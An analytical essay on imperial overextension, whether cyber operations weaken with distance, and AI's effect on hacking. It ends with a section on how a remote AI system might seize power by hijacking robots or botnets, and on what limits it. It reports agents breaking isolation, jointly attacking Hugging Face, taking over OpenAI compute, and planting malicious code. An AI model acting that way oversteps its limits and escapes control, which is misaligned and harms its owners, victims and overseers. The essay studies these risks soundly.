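In Germany, some of the groups that supported expansion also limited it. The war ministry resisted a much larger army for years, partly because a larger army would have needed more middle-class officers. In 1909 the Conservatives voted against a wider inheritance tax, although the government needed money for the fleet they had supported. When war came in 1914, Germany's fleet was too small to defeat Britain's, and its army had fewer troops than its plan for invading France required.

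## Does overextension cause great powers to decline?

A state can lose money on conquests for decades and remain a great power. To show that overextension caused its decline, a historian needs evidence that its commitments outgrew its resources, that paying for them slowed its economy, and that it lost power as a result. Any of these can be true without the others. A state can also decline without overextending, because other countries grow faster.

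### Kennedy and Gilpin

In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), which covers 1500 to 1980, Paul Kennedy argued that the side with more productive resources usually wins long wars, and that the ranking of powers keeps changing because their economies grow at different rates. In his account, a leading power takes on commitments while it is rich. When its share of world output falls, it still has those commitments and feels less safe, so it spends more on its armed forces. That leaves less to invest, which slows growth further.

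Gilpin had described a similar process in *War and Change in World Politics*. A society divides its income between protection, consumption and investment. Protection becomes more expensive for the leading power because weapons cost more, rivals grow stronger and allies leave it to pay for the common defence. Its people also get used to consuming more, so investment shrinks. Meanwhile, other countries copy the technology and organisation that gave the leading power its advantage, without paying to invent them.

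Whether military spending slows growth depends on what the country gives up to pay for it. Suppose an economy invests 20 percent of its income and grows by 1 percent a year for every 5 percent it invests. It then raises military spending by 5 percent of income:

| Source of the extra 5 percent | Investment | Yearly growth | Economy after 30 years (now = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from consumption | 20% | 4% | 324 |
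| One-fifth from investment | 19% | 3.8% | 306 |
| All from investment | 15% | 3% | 243 |

Kennedy's argument depends on something close to the bottom row. In the 1980s Japan spent about 1 percent of its national income on defence and the United States about 6 percent, and Japan grew faster, as he would expect. But South Korea and Taiwan spent roughly the same share as the United States and grew faster than Japan.

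The spread of technology could cause relative decline even if military spending did not contribute. If a rival starts with an economy a quarter the size of the leader's and grows by 5 percent a year against the leader's 2, it catches up in 48 years. If the leader cuts its army and grows by 3 percent instead, the rival still catches up, but it takes 72 years.

### Habsburg Spain

In the sixteenth century, the Habsburg kings of Spain ruled much of Italy, the Netherlands and the Americas, and fought the Ottomans, France, England and Dutch rebels. American silver supplied nearly 20 percent of the crown's income. The crown also sold *juros*, long-term bonds secured on particular taxes, and took out *asientos*, short-term loans from bankers in Genoa and elsewhere.

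In *Ferguson's Law*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2025) lists eight defaults by the Spanish crown between 1557 and 1662. In most of them the crown turned short-term loans into more *juros* (long-term bonds), so it kept its lenders but owed more interest every year. Payments on the *juros* took over 40 percent of revenue by the late sixteenth century, and in Castile they rose from 52 percent in 1667 to 87 percent in 1687.

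Ferguson also cites an estimate that war took 75 percent of government spending between 1556 and 1659. This is hard to reconcile with his other figures. If revenue was 100 and interest took 40, that 40 could be at most the remaining 25 percent of spending, so total spending was at least 160 and war cost at least 120. But he reports that from 1566 to 1596 Castile's revenue exceeded all its spending apart from interest. The estimate may leave the *juros*, which the crown paid from earmarked taxes, out of total spending.

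Spain's commitments outgrew its revenue, and it lost power. Portugal broke away in 1640, Spain recognised Dutch independence in 1648, and it gave up territory to France in 1659. Castile's income per head, which had grown in the sixteenth century, shrank in the seventeenth. Spain borrowed heavily before this decline, which supports Kennedy's argument. But plague killed perhaps a tenth of Castile's people around 1600, and the tax system would have been a burden even in peacetime, because nobles and clergy were largely exempt.

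The Dutch also borrowed heavily, but at much lower interest rates. By 1752 they owed 250 million guilders, and the market rate on their bonds had fallen as low as 2.5 percent. At that rate, interest on the debt came to 6.25 million a year. At 13.8 percent, the median return on Philip II's *asientos*, a debt of only 50 million would have cost 6.9 million a year. Kennedy himself thought the Habsburgs lost by a narrow margin, to enemies who were also under severe strain.

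### The Soviet Union

Nobody outside the Soviet Union knew how much it spent on its armed forces, and its own leaders may not have known either. In 1976 the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) roughly doubled its estimate, from 6–8 percent of national output to 11–13 percent, because it had concluded that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than it had thought, so the same weapons must have cost more. Its estimates for the 1980s reached 15 to 17 percent, and some Soviet officials later said 20 percent or more. The published defence budget was about 20 billion roubles until 1989, when the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, gave a figure of 77 billion.

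The size of the economy was also uncertain. If the armed forces cost 100, they take up 14 percent of an economy of 700 but 20 percent of an economy of 500.

On any of the higher estimates, the Soviet Union carried a much heavier military burden than the United States, but it is less clear that this slowed its growth. By the CIA's figures, growth fell from around 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 2 percent by the early 1980s, while the military share of output changed much less. Investment took a growing share over the same period, so military spending doesn't seem to have crowded it out, but that investment produced less and less. In *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995), the economists William Easterly and Stanley Fischer found tentative evidence that defence spending had contributed modestly to the slowdown. Their result may understate the harm, since the arms industry also took many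 of the best engineers.

Gorbachev tried to reduce Soviet overextension. He announced a cut of 500,000 troops in 1988, left Afghanistan in 1989 and let Eastern Europe's communist governments fall later that year. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 anyway. The oil price had roughly halved in 1986, his economic reforms had disrupted supplies, and nationalists in the republics saw that Moscow was no longer willing to use much force. Overextension helps explain why he wanted reform but explains the collapse less well.

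### Was the United States declining in the 1980s?

Kennedy thought the United States risked overstretch too. It still had the alliances and bases it had acquired after 1945, when its share of world output was far larger. It was running large budget deficits, and it had gone from the world's largest creditor to its largest debtor within a few years. He expected relative decline rather than collapse, and he advised American leaders to manage it so that it happened "slowly and smoothly".

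The political scientist Samuel Huntington replied in *The U.S. – Decline or Renewal?* (1988) that this was the fifth wave of warnings about American decline since the 1950s. He argued that the American share of world output had been fairly steady since about 1970, and that the deficits came from recent tax and spending choices that a government could reverse. He thought Americans were endangering their economy by consuming too much, not by defending Europe.

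In *Bound to Lead* (1990), Joseph Nye objected to using the years after 1945 as a baseline for measuring American decline, because the war had ruined every other large economy. He also noted that the American defence burden had fallen from about 10 percent of national output in the 1950s to 6 percent. If overstretch was slowing the economy, it should have done more harm when the burden was heavier, but growth was faster then.

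Kennedy's forecast did poorly over the next decade. He had expected Japan to keep rising, but its stock and property bubble burst, and the Soviet Union broke up. American growth picked up, and the budget went from a deficit of more than 4 percent of GDP in 1992 to a surplus of more than 2 percent in 2000. At market exchange rates, the United States produced about a quarter of the world's output in both 1980 and 2024. Its share has fallen if we adjust for price differences between countries, mostly because of China's growth, which Kennedy did foresee.

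But the United States had also cut defence to about 3 percent of GDP by 2000, so these years don't show what would have happened if it had kept spending 6 percent. Huntington thought that warnings of decline helped to prevent it. That may be true, but it makes the warnings very hard to refute, since the people who gave them can claim credit when nothing goes wrong. And the United States could cut defence spending safely because its main rival had collapsed, which few declining powers can count on.

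### What do declining powers do?

If overextension is a trap, declining states should keep their commitments and continue to decline. MacDonald and Parent (2011), in *Graceful Decline*, tested this on 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power dropped in the ranking by economic output and stayed down for at least five years. Their Belfer Center summary, *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, reports that in 11 to 15 of these cases the power retrenched, meaning that it reduced its commitments. Britain's settlements with its rivals after 1900 are a familiar example.

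After large declines, these powers signed an average of 3.6 new alliance agreements over five years, compared with 1.75 for the average great power. They were 26 percent less likely to start a dispute. Their military spending grew by 2.2 percent, compared with 8.4 percent for other powers, so on average their spending rose more slowly but did not fall. The faster a state declined, the more it retrenched. Democracies and autocracies were about equally likely to retrench, which does not fit well with Snyder's view that some political systems find restraint much harder.

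The evidence that states often retrench is much better than the evidence that retrenchment restores their rank. Six of the 15 states that retrenched regained their old rank, and none of the other three did. But if six recoveries were scattered at random among the 18 cases, all six would fall among the 15 retrenchers about 27 percent of the time. States that could retrench may also have been in less danger to begin with.

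Defense One (2018) reports that MacDonald and Parent's later book, which covers 16 cases, again found that most states cut back promptly and in proportion to their decline. In *The Dynamics of US Retrenchment in the Middle East*, MacDonald and Parent (2024) argue that a power can leave a region more easily if capable local states can take over, if its commitments there do not depend on each other, and if conquest is difficult. Brooks, Wohlforth and Ikenberry oppose American retrenchment because they think its supporters exaggerate the costs of the country's commitments and overlook the benefits.

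### Ferguson's debt rule

Ferguson proposes a simpler warning sign. A great power that spends more on its debt than on defence, he argues, risks losing its position, because interest takes money from the armed forces and rivals notice. He named the rule after Adam Ferguson, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher who warned about public debt. His own cases give it mixed support:

| Power | Debt costs compared with military spending | What followed |
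|---|---|---|
| France, 1780 | 43% of the budget, against 25% for the war department | Revolution in 1789 |
| Britain, 1792 | 55% of the budget, against 37% | Victory over Napoleon and a larger empire |
| Ottoman Empire, 1875 | 2.7 times as high | Default, then foreign control of important taxes |
| Austria-Hungary, 1867–1913 | Higher in most years | Defeat and break-up in 1918 |
| Germany, 1893–1913 | About a tenth as high | Defeat and revolution in 1918 |
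| Britain, 1933 | 5.5% of GDP, against 2.4% | Late rearmament, victory in 1945, loss of empire |

Britain is the biggest problem for Ferguson's rule. According to the figures in the table, its interest payments exceeded its defence spending for most of the eighteenth century, though other estimates put the start of this only in 1790. Debt service took more than half of central government spending in almost every year from 1818 to 1854, when Britain was the world's leading power. Interest also exceeded defence spending in the United States from 1790 to 1809 and in the 1920s, both times while the country was rising. Ferguson concedes that a power can recover, and that all the great powers obeyed his rule in 1913, just before a war that destroyed four empires.

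He also applies his definition inconsistently. He defines the limit using both interest and repayments of principal, but his American figures include only interest. The United States government repays and reborrows trillions of dollars a year, so if principal counted, it would have crossed the limit decades ago.

A country can also exceed the limit because it spends little on defence, and it may spend little because it is safe. In Kennedy's theory a great power declines because it spends too much on its armed forces, while in Ferguson's it ends up spending too little. A government therefore can't use the two theories together to decide whether to raise or cut its defence budget.

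By Ferguson's figures, the United States crossed the limit in 2024, when it spent 3.1 percent of GDP on interest and 3.0 percent on defence. The Business Times' *US posts US$1.99 trillion budget gap for 2026 on spending rise* (2026) puts net interest at a record $1.05 trillion for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. The president of the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget said that month, in *CBO Estimates $2.0 Trillion Deficit for First 11 Months of FY 2026* (2026), that interest still exceeded defence spending. The gap seems to have been widening, since interest rose by 7 percent and Defense Department spending by 4 percent in the first half of the fiscal year, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for March 2026* (2026).

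President Trump has called for nearly $500 billion more for defence. Fortune (2026) notes that a Pentagon budget of $1.5 trillion would again exceed interest payments, but only for a time, since forecasts put interest at $2.1 trillion by 2036. Borrowing the extra $500 billion every year would satisfy Ferguson's rule at first but add to the debt. At 4 percent, the government would owe another $200 billion a year in interest after ten years.

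We can judge the danger better from how fast the debt grows relative to the economy. If debt is a share d of GDP, the interest rate is r, the growth rate is g and the deficit before interest is a share p of GDP, the debt share changes each year by about

(r − g)d + p

American debt is about the size of the economy, so the debt ratio, d, is close to 1. The 2026 deficit was roughly 6 percent of GDP, and a little over half of it was interest, so the deficit before interest, p, was about 3 percent. Even if the economy grew as fast as the interest rate, the debt ratio would rise by about 3 percentage points a year. The CBO's director said in October 2026 that growth alone could not plausibly stabilise the debt.

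Higher taxes or lower spending could close a gap of 3 percent, and the budget improved by twice that much in the 1990s. Foreign commitments are not the main cause of the gap. Social Security and Medicare, the pension and health programmes for older Americans, cost $2.74 trillion in 2026, far more than defence.

### Cause, symptom or label?

If overextension causes decline, the burden of a state's commitments should grow before its economy weakens, and the state would have been stronger with lighter commitments. Seventeenth-century Spain fits this best, although plague and bad taxes did some of the damage. If the economy slows first and old commitments then become unaffordable, overextension is more of a symptom. This describes much of the Soviet case, since growth fell while military spending's share of the economy stayed roughly level.

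In other cases, historians may call a state overextended only because they know that it fell. Britain around 1820 had just fought a very expensive war, and its debt was far larger than its yearly income. If it had lost its empire in the following decades, the war and the debt would look like an obvious explanation. The same would be true of the American deficits of the 1980s if the United States, rather than the Soviet Union, had broken up in 1991.

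Most declining powers in MacDonald and Parent's study cut back their commitments, so overextension looks more like an error that states can correct than one they cannot escape. But to correct it, a state needs time, lenders, and rivals that do not attack while it cuts back. Spain had lenders but kept fighting, and Gorbachev cut back when the Soviet state was already weak.

Forecasts test the theory more fairly than explanations made afterwards. Kennedy's forecast for the United States did poorly over its first decade. Ferguson has now made another, but he gives no date by which the decline should be visible.

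## Do cyber operations lose strength with distance?

A cyber operation uses flaws in someone else's computer systems to steal information, disrupt services or cause damage. The code can reach the other side of the world in about a tenth of a second, because a signal in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second. By comparison, the East India Company's letters took six months to reach Calcutta. Sheldon (2011), in *Deciphering Cyberpower*, argued that range does not matter in cyberspace as it does on land, at sea or in the air. He also thought attackers needed little money or skill. Most of the people who attacked Estonian websites in 2007 and Georgian ones in 2008 were not experts and had downloaded ready-made software.

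If delivery were all that mattered, Boulding's gradient would be zero for cyber operations. But attackers usually have other work to do:

- find a weakness in the target's systems
- gain access without anyone noticing
- learn the target well enough to predict how it will respond
- cause the effect they want
- keep their access for as long as they need it

The attackers in Estonia and Georgia could skip most of this because they only flooded websites with traffic. That caused a lot of disruption but, as Sheldon notes, did not sway the Estonian government. Attacks that do more damage need much more preparation. Delivering them is then a small part of the effort, much as the long haul was the cheap part of the journey in Wohlstetter's studies.

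### Where the time goes

Most of the figures for Ukraine's power grid and NotPetya come from Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma*. Maschmeyer interviewed Ukrainian security experts and compared forensic reports.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, 2009–10 | about 5 years | about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges | months |
| Ukraine's power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without power | 6 hours |
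| Ukraine's power grid, 2016 | 31 months | part of Kyiv without power | 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | about 500,000 computers in Ukraine, and others in some 65 countries | days to weeks, with much data lost for good |
| Viasat, 2022 | not public | tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe | days to weeks |

Stuxnet was a computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, that damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so someone had to carry the code inside. Journalists reported in 2019 that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had helped. If so, distance was little obstacle to the attackers until they had to get the code into the plant, which required a local collaborator. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

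The political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded from Stuxnet that such attacks are harder to carry out, and easier to defend against, than most people had assumed. He thought the attacks slightly increased the power of strong states over weak ones. Stuxnet fits this view well, since few countries could have spent five years studying another country's nuclear plant.

Most of the preparation time for the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid went into learning to operate the control systems. Sandworm, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence, sent its first deceptive emails to power companies in May 2014. It needed about five months to get from office computers to the control systems, and another fourteen to learn how to operate them. In December 2015 it cut power to 230,000 people. Staff switched to manual control and restored power within six hours. Sandworm was also lucky that the companies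 had not acted on the intrusion when they noticed it months earlier.

A year later Sandworm attacked a substation near Kyiv with more advanced malware that could, in theory, have caused lasting physical damage. A mistake in the code kept that part from working, and the power was back in 75 minutes. Maschmeyer counts 31 months of preparation for this attack, but 19 of them came before the first attack, so Sandworm needed only 12 more months to build on what it already knew.

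NotPetya took much less time because it did not have to control any machinery. Sandworm hid it in an update to a popular Ukrainian accounting program, and from there it spread by itself, destroying data. Maschmeyer estimates that it cut Ukraine's GDP by about 0.5 percent in 2017. But it also reached companies around the world, including Russia's state oil company, Rosneft. The Danish shipping firm Maersk spent ten days reinstalling about 45,000 computers. The United States then sanctioned Russian intelligence officers and later indicted six of them.

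NotPetya probably came the closest of these attacks to losing no strength with distance. This was a disadvantage for Russia because Sandworm could not keep the malware in Ukraine, whereas an army that weakens with distance at least stays roughly where its general sends it.

The cyberattack on Viasat, an American satellite company, began on 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It disabled modems that used the company's satellite and cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Viasat shipped almost 30,000 replacement modems, and some customers waited weeks. Wilde (2024), in *Russia’s Countervalue Cyber Approach*, thinks Russia probably hoped to disrupt Ukrainian military communications. A Ukrainian official first called the attack a huge loss, but later said its effect had been limited because the army relied mainly on other links.

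Preparation may depend on how familiar the attacker is with the target. Maschmeyer points out that Russia had unusual advantages in Ukraine, including similar languages, spies inside Ukrainian institutions and Russian technology in many industrial plants. A state might therefore find it easier to attack a familiar country 10,000 kilometres away than an unfamiliar one next door. We can't judge how large this effect is from one pair of countries, particularly since Russia and Ukraine are also neighbours.

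### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer argues that attackers face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Intensity covers how badly an operation affects each target and how many it affects. Control means the attackers can decide what happens and to whom.

The trade-off arises because attackers work in secret through systems that other people designed. If they hurry, they have less time to study the target and make more mistakes. If they attack more systems, someone is more likely to notice them. To keep an attack precise, they need more preparation or fewer targets. They can improve one or even two of speed, scale and precision, but usually by giving up some of the rest.

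The 2014 attack on Ukraine's election commission was fast and ambitious. The hackers prepared it in about two months and disabled the commission's computers four days before a presidential election. They had overlooked its backups, so the vote went ahead. After NotPetya, Sandworm released a related program called BadRabbit and kept it from spreading by itself. BadRabbit took about twice as long to develop and hit only about 200 targets, most of them in Russia.

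This evidence is suggestive, but five operations against one country are a small sample, and Sandworm carried out four of them. The theory is also hard to refute. NotPetya was fast and did more economic damage than the others combined, but Maschmeyer counts its wide spread as a loss of control. That seems right for the victims abroad but is less clear for those in Ukraine, whom Sandworm meant to hit.

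Attackers can also get better at all three with practice. In October 2022 Sandworm caused another blackout in Ukraine. The security company Mandiant estimated that the group might have developed the part that affected the power equipment in as little as two months. This doesn't contradict Maschmeyer, whose trade-off applies when everything else, including skill, is equal, but it means that his preparation times can change. Russia still relied mostly on missiles and drones to damage the grid that autumn.

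Keeping access to a network can be as difficult as gaining it, because after an attack the victim knows where to look for the intruder. Wilde describes how Russian military intelligence knocked out Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, in late 2023. The attackers apparently gave up long-standing access to the company's network to do so, and Kyivstar restored service within days.

In *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, a reply to a critic, Maschmeyer (2022) added that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. A government that wants to stop an invasion next week cannot wait nineteen months. It could prepare access to many countries in advance, but then it would have to keep all of it secret.

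### Can an attacker keep what it gains?

The political scientist Erik Gartzke argued in 2013 that cyber attacks rarely bring lasting gains unless the attacker follows them with physical force. Disabling a victim's computers causes a temporary loss but doesn't give the attacker possession of anything. He compared this to Japan's 1941 raid on Pearl Harbor, which was useful mainly because Japan's army and navy were ready to seize South-East Asia while the American fleet recovered.

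In the earlier example of Boulding's model, A's army reached B's base with a strength of 20 and faced 40. A cyber attack that disabled more than half of B's strength would let A win. But if B recovers in a week and A's army needs a month to arrive, B will be back to 40 by then. Distance therefore still matters, because A must either cause damage that lasts longer or already have forces nearby.

Gartzke therefore expected cyber attacks to help countries that were already strong. He also thought such attacks were poorly suited to making threats. To make a threat believable, an attacker has to reveal something about what it can do, and the victim can then look for the weakness and fix it. If the attacker stays anonymous, the victim also does not know whom to surrender to.

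The record of coercion so far supports him. *Bits and Bullets* (Deterding and Safko, 2018) describes a study in which Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness examined 192 cyber incidents and found that only 5.7 percent, or about 11, achieved any coercive success. By comparison, 34 percent of the 204 attempts at economic sanctions in Hufbauer and Schott's data succeeded. The comparison understates hackers' success, though, because much of what they do is spying, which isn't meant to coerce anyone. Among incidents intended to degrade the target's systems, over 30 percent had some success.

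Wilde finds that Russia's cyberattacks on Ukrainian civilian services brought no discernible political or battlefield gain. They angered Ukrainians and helped bring in Western technical assistance. However, cyber operations that did help on the battlefield might remain secret for years, so public evidence may understate how useful such operations are.

### Do small gains add up?

The main reply to this argument is *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), by Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett. They think scholars have judged cyber operations by the wrong standard. States are constantly in contact through computer networks, and a state that keeps exploiting its rivals' weaknesses can gain power without fighting or issuing threats. Each operation may achieve little, but a long campaign could change the balance of power.

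Whether small gains add up depends on how quickly the victim recovers. Suppose a campaign gains g a month and the victim undoes a fraction d of the accumulated gains each month. The total then levels off at

g / d

If the campaign gains 1 unit a month, its total never exceeds 2 when the victim undoes half of it each month, but can reach 50 when the victim undoes only 2 percent.

Power cuts are closer to the first case, because power is restored and the next attack has to start again, while theft is closer to the second. A company can change its passwords after a design is stolen, but the thief still has the design. North Korea, for example, benefits from theft without needing any victim to give in to a threat. Its hackers stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to the analysis firm Chainalysis. That is perhaps 6 percent of the country's national income, before the cost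 of laundering the money.

Maschmeyer (2023), in *A new and better quiet option?*, accepts part of this. He distinguishes three strategies of subversion: manipulating a government's policy, eroding a country's strength and overthrowing its government. He concludes that cyber operations can only erode a country's strength. Lindsay has also come to see Stuxnet as part of a longer campaign. An announcement of one of his talks at the Hertie School describes Stuxnet as part of two decades of discreet operations.

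The persistence argument is convincing about stealing money and information, but not about governing a country. A state could steal designs from every company in France and still be unable to collect taxes there. Its victims could also steal from it in return.

### Does attack cost less than defence?

Many strategists have thought that attackers have a cost advantage because defenders must protect everything while an attacker needs only one way in. Huntley and Shives, in *The Offense-Defense Balance in Cyberspace*, review several versions of this argument. Martin Libicki, for example, held that defenders must spend far more than a dollar to offset each additional dollar spent on attack.

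The historian of technology Rebecca Slayton objected to such general claims in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017). She argued that the balance depends on who is attacking whom, what each side wants and how well each manages its technology. Attackers often succeed because defenders run their systems badly, and because breaking something or stealing a file is a simpler goal than keeping a whole network secure. Causing precise physical damage is much harder. She estimated that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers considerably more than it cost Iran.

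But Slayton also estimated that each side valued the outcome at about a hundred times what it spent. An attacker that spends 50 to cause 10 of damage still gains if it values the resulting delay at 5,000. By Gilpin's rule, an operation's cost alone doesn't determine whether it is worth carrying out.

Gray (2013), in *Making Strategic Sense of Cyber Power*, was more confident about defence. He thought that cyber attacks would often succeed but rarely do deadly harm, and that the same attack should not work twice because the victim would repair the weakness. But organisations are often slow to make repairs. Three months before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft released a fix for one of the main flaws that the attack used, but many companies had not installed it.

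### What has AI made cheaper?

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at only a few decision points in each campaign. If people now do 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations.

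That is the most it could mean, because the people may have kept the hardest tasks. The model also made mistakes, sometimes returning passwords that did not work or presenting public information as secret. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for them to check its account.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has run more controlled tests. It built a simulated company network and had AI models attempt a 32-step attack, from finding a way in to controlling the whole network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In 2024 a leading model completed fewer than two steps on average. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 3 out of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. That model did not finish a second simulation, based on industrial control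 equipment, but in May the institute reported that a later version had finished both simulations in some of its attempts. More capable models have appeared since, so these results understate what AI can now do.

The simulation left out active defenders and much of the security software that real companies use. The models also paid no penalty for setting off alarms. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success and nobody is watching, an attacker who tries five times has an 83 percent chance of getting in. Suppose instead that defenders notice half of the failed attempts and shut the attacker out for good. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance is then only

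0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 46 percent

Good defenders would probably also make each attempt less likely to succeed.

AI seems to have most reduced the effort of finding weaknesses and turning them into working attacks. In tests on part of the Firefox browser, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations about two months later, did so 181 times. The tests left out some of the browser's protections, so these attacks would not have worked on an ordinary user's computer.

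There is less evidence for the later stages. If AI had made the first five months of work on the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid ten times faster, the whole operation would have taken 14.5 months instead of 19, a reduction of less than a quarter. To shorten it much further, AI would have to help the attackers learn how the power companies worked. It might do this well where manuals and similar equipment are available, but Sandworm's mistake in 2016 suggests that an untested attack can easily fail on a real system. A model that can complete a simulation may not be able to handle an old substation with undocumented repairs.

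AI may also make it easier to keep access to a victim's network, since a program can monitor it at all hours and adapt to changes. But AI can make an intrusion easier to notice if it does thousands of things a careful person would avoid, and defenders can use AI to look for intrusions. So far there is little public evidence about which effect is larger.

### Do defenders gain equally?

Defenders can use the same tools to find weaknesses, and they have some advantages. They usually have the source code and can test their own systems without hiding. In a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA in 2025, automated systems found 54 of 63 flaws the organisers planted in widely used software, and fixed 43. The average cost was about $152 a task. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said in April 2026 that it had fixed 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos Preview.

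But a fix protects nobody until people install it. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix known flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, and fully fixed only about half of them within the year. Once a fix is public, attackers can study it to find the flaw. If this once took them 40 days, an organisation that updated after 32 days would have been safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days, the same organisation is exposed for 30.

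Software companies with good engineers may therefore gain at least as much from AI as attackers do. Hospitals, small utilities and factories probably gain less, because some cannot turn off a machine to update it and others run equipment whose maker no longer supplies fixes. This is close to Slayton's view that the balance between offence and defence depends on particular organisations, and AI could widen the differences between them.

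Recovery also depends on equipment and staff. Ukraine's power companies restored power quickly after the 2015 cyberattack because their staff could still operate old equipment by hand. A country with newer, more automated substations might have better security but take longer to recover from a successful attack.

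## Which of these limits would bind an AI system acting remotely?

A digital actor is an AI system, or many copies of one, that pursues aims through computer networks and has no body of its own. It doesn't have to travel, and its messages arrive almost at once, but it runs on chips that people own, power and repair.

Two incidents in July 2026 give some idea of what today's AI systems can do outside their instructions. OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, and meant to keep them apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the testing organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Later that month, an agent that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)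 was testing tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Neither incident seems to have given an AI system lasting control over anything.

Most arguments about AI takeover concern hypothetical systems that would outperform human experts at nearly everything and might control robots too. The limits on empires would probably constrain such systems less than they constrain today's:

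| Limit | AI systems today | A hypothetical system with its own robots and factories |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Weak on networks, strong where a task needs hands | Weak wherever it already has machines |
| Supply | Strong, because people own and repair the hardware | Weak once robots can do every necessary job |
| Occupation | Strong, because it needs people's help | Weak if it needs neither their work nor their taxes |
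| Delegates | Uncertain, since agents have both cooperated and clashed | Uncertain |
| Home politics | Strong when the owners notice and act | Depends on who can still switch it off |

### Does distance still matter?

Suppose that in Boulding's model A has a strength of 100 and B has 40. Over a network, A loses 10 on the way, so it arrives with 90 and prevails. On the ground it loses 70, arrives with 30 and fails. A could read B's email and empty its bank accounts but still be unable to walk into B's power stations.

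A digital actor can get around this if it can take over machines that B already has. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, considers an AI that hacks into the robots and autonomous weapons of a state's own army. Under the earlier formula for defections, A needs just over 5 of B's 40 to change sides if it arrives with 30, and just over 20 if it has no physical force of its own. A country that replaced more than half of its army with robots could therefore, in principle, lose to an attacker that had no army.

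Armies can keep their weapons off public networks, as Iran did with its centrifuges at Natanz, so that someone has to physically carry an attack in. They can also unplug a machine once they know an attacker controls it. A remote attacker would have to win before the army disconnected the machines it controlled, or have help nearby.

Boulding also treated strength as fixed, whereas an AI system's strength might grow quickly. If states can use power to gain more power, why has none of them ended up with all of it? One possible answer is that the loss of strength with distance offsets this growth. Suppose a state's strength falls by a constant share with every kilometre, and state A loses 95 percent of its strength on the way to state B. A must then be more than 20 times as strong as B to conquer it.

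If A adds 50 units of strength a year and B adds 10, and both start from nothing, A will always be five times as strong as B. B keeps a smaller territory, but it survives. If A instead grows by a larger percentage than B every year, its lead has no ceiling. Starting from equal strength, A needs this long before it can conquer B:

| Yearly growth in the ratio of A's strength to B's | A loses 95% on the way | A loses 10% on the way |
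|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 101 years | less than 4 years |
| 100% | a little over 4 years | about 8 weeks |

Relay horses and steamships moved empires partway towards the right-hand column. A digital actor might move right and down at the same time, which no empire has done.

The weak point of this model is its assumption that B learns nothing from A as A pulls ahead. Britain industrialised first, but its rivals copied the machines. Rivals could also copy or steal an AI system, so a lead that doubles every year for four years seems unlikely. An eight-week lead seems much more plausible, but it would be enough only if A lost little strength over the distance to B. That might be true of an attack on B's computers but not of an attempt to hold its territory.

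### Who controls the chips and the electricity?

An AI system can run only where there are suitable chips, electricity and cooling, whereas a Mongol army could graze its horses on the land it crossed. The largest data centres are also easy to find. Most of the world's advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, which depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML.

Other countries could use this dependence to restrain whichever country leads in AI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) mentions threats to withhold essential parts for chip-making. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) But if a group of allied governments led instead, it might include the whole chip supply chain, and the threat would not work.

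Withholding replacement chips also works slowly. If 9 percent of a data centre's chips fail each year, about half still work after seven years. Cutting off the electricity is much faster, since backup generators usually have fuel for only a few days.

The owner can also stop the programs. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents attacking Hugging Face, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but think an outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

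But owners can't stop activity they haven't noticed. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and then connected it to Hugging Face. In November, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing. The agents controlled the software, but OpenAI still had the buildings and the power supply.

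An AI that spread to other people's computers would be harder to switch off. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of AIs could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Most computers are far too small to run a leading AI model, so such a swarm would probably need data centres for most of its work.

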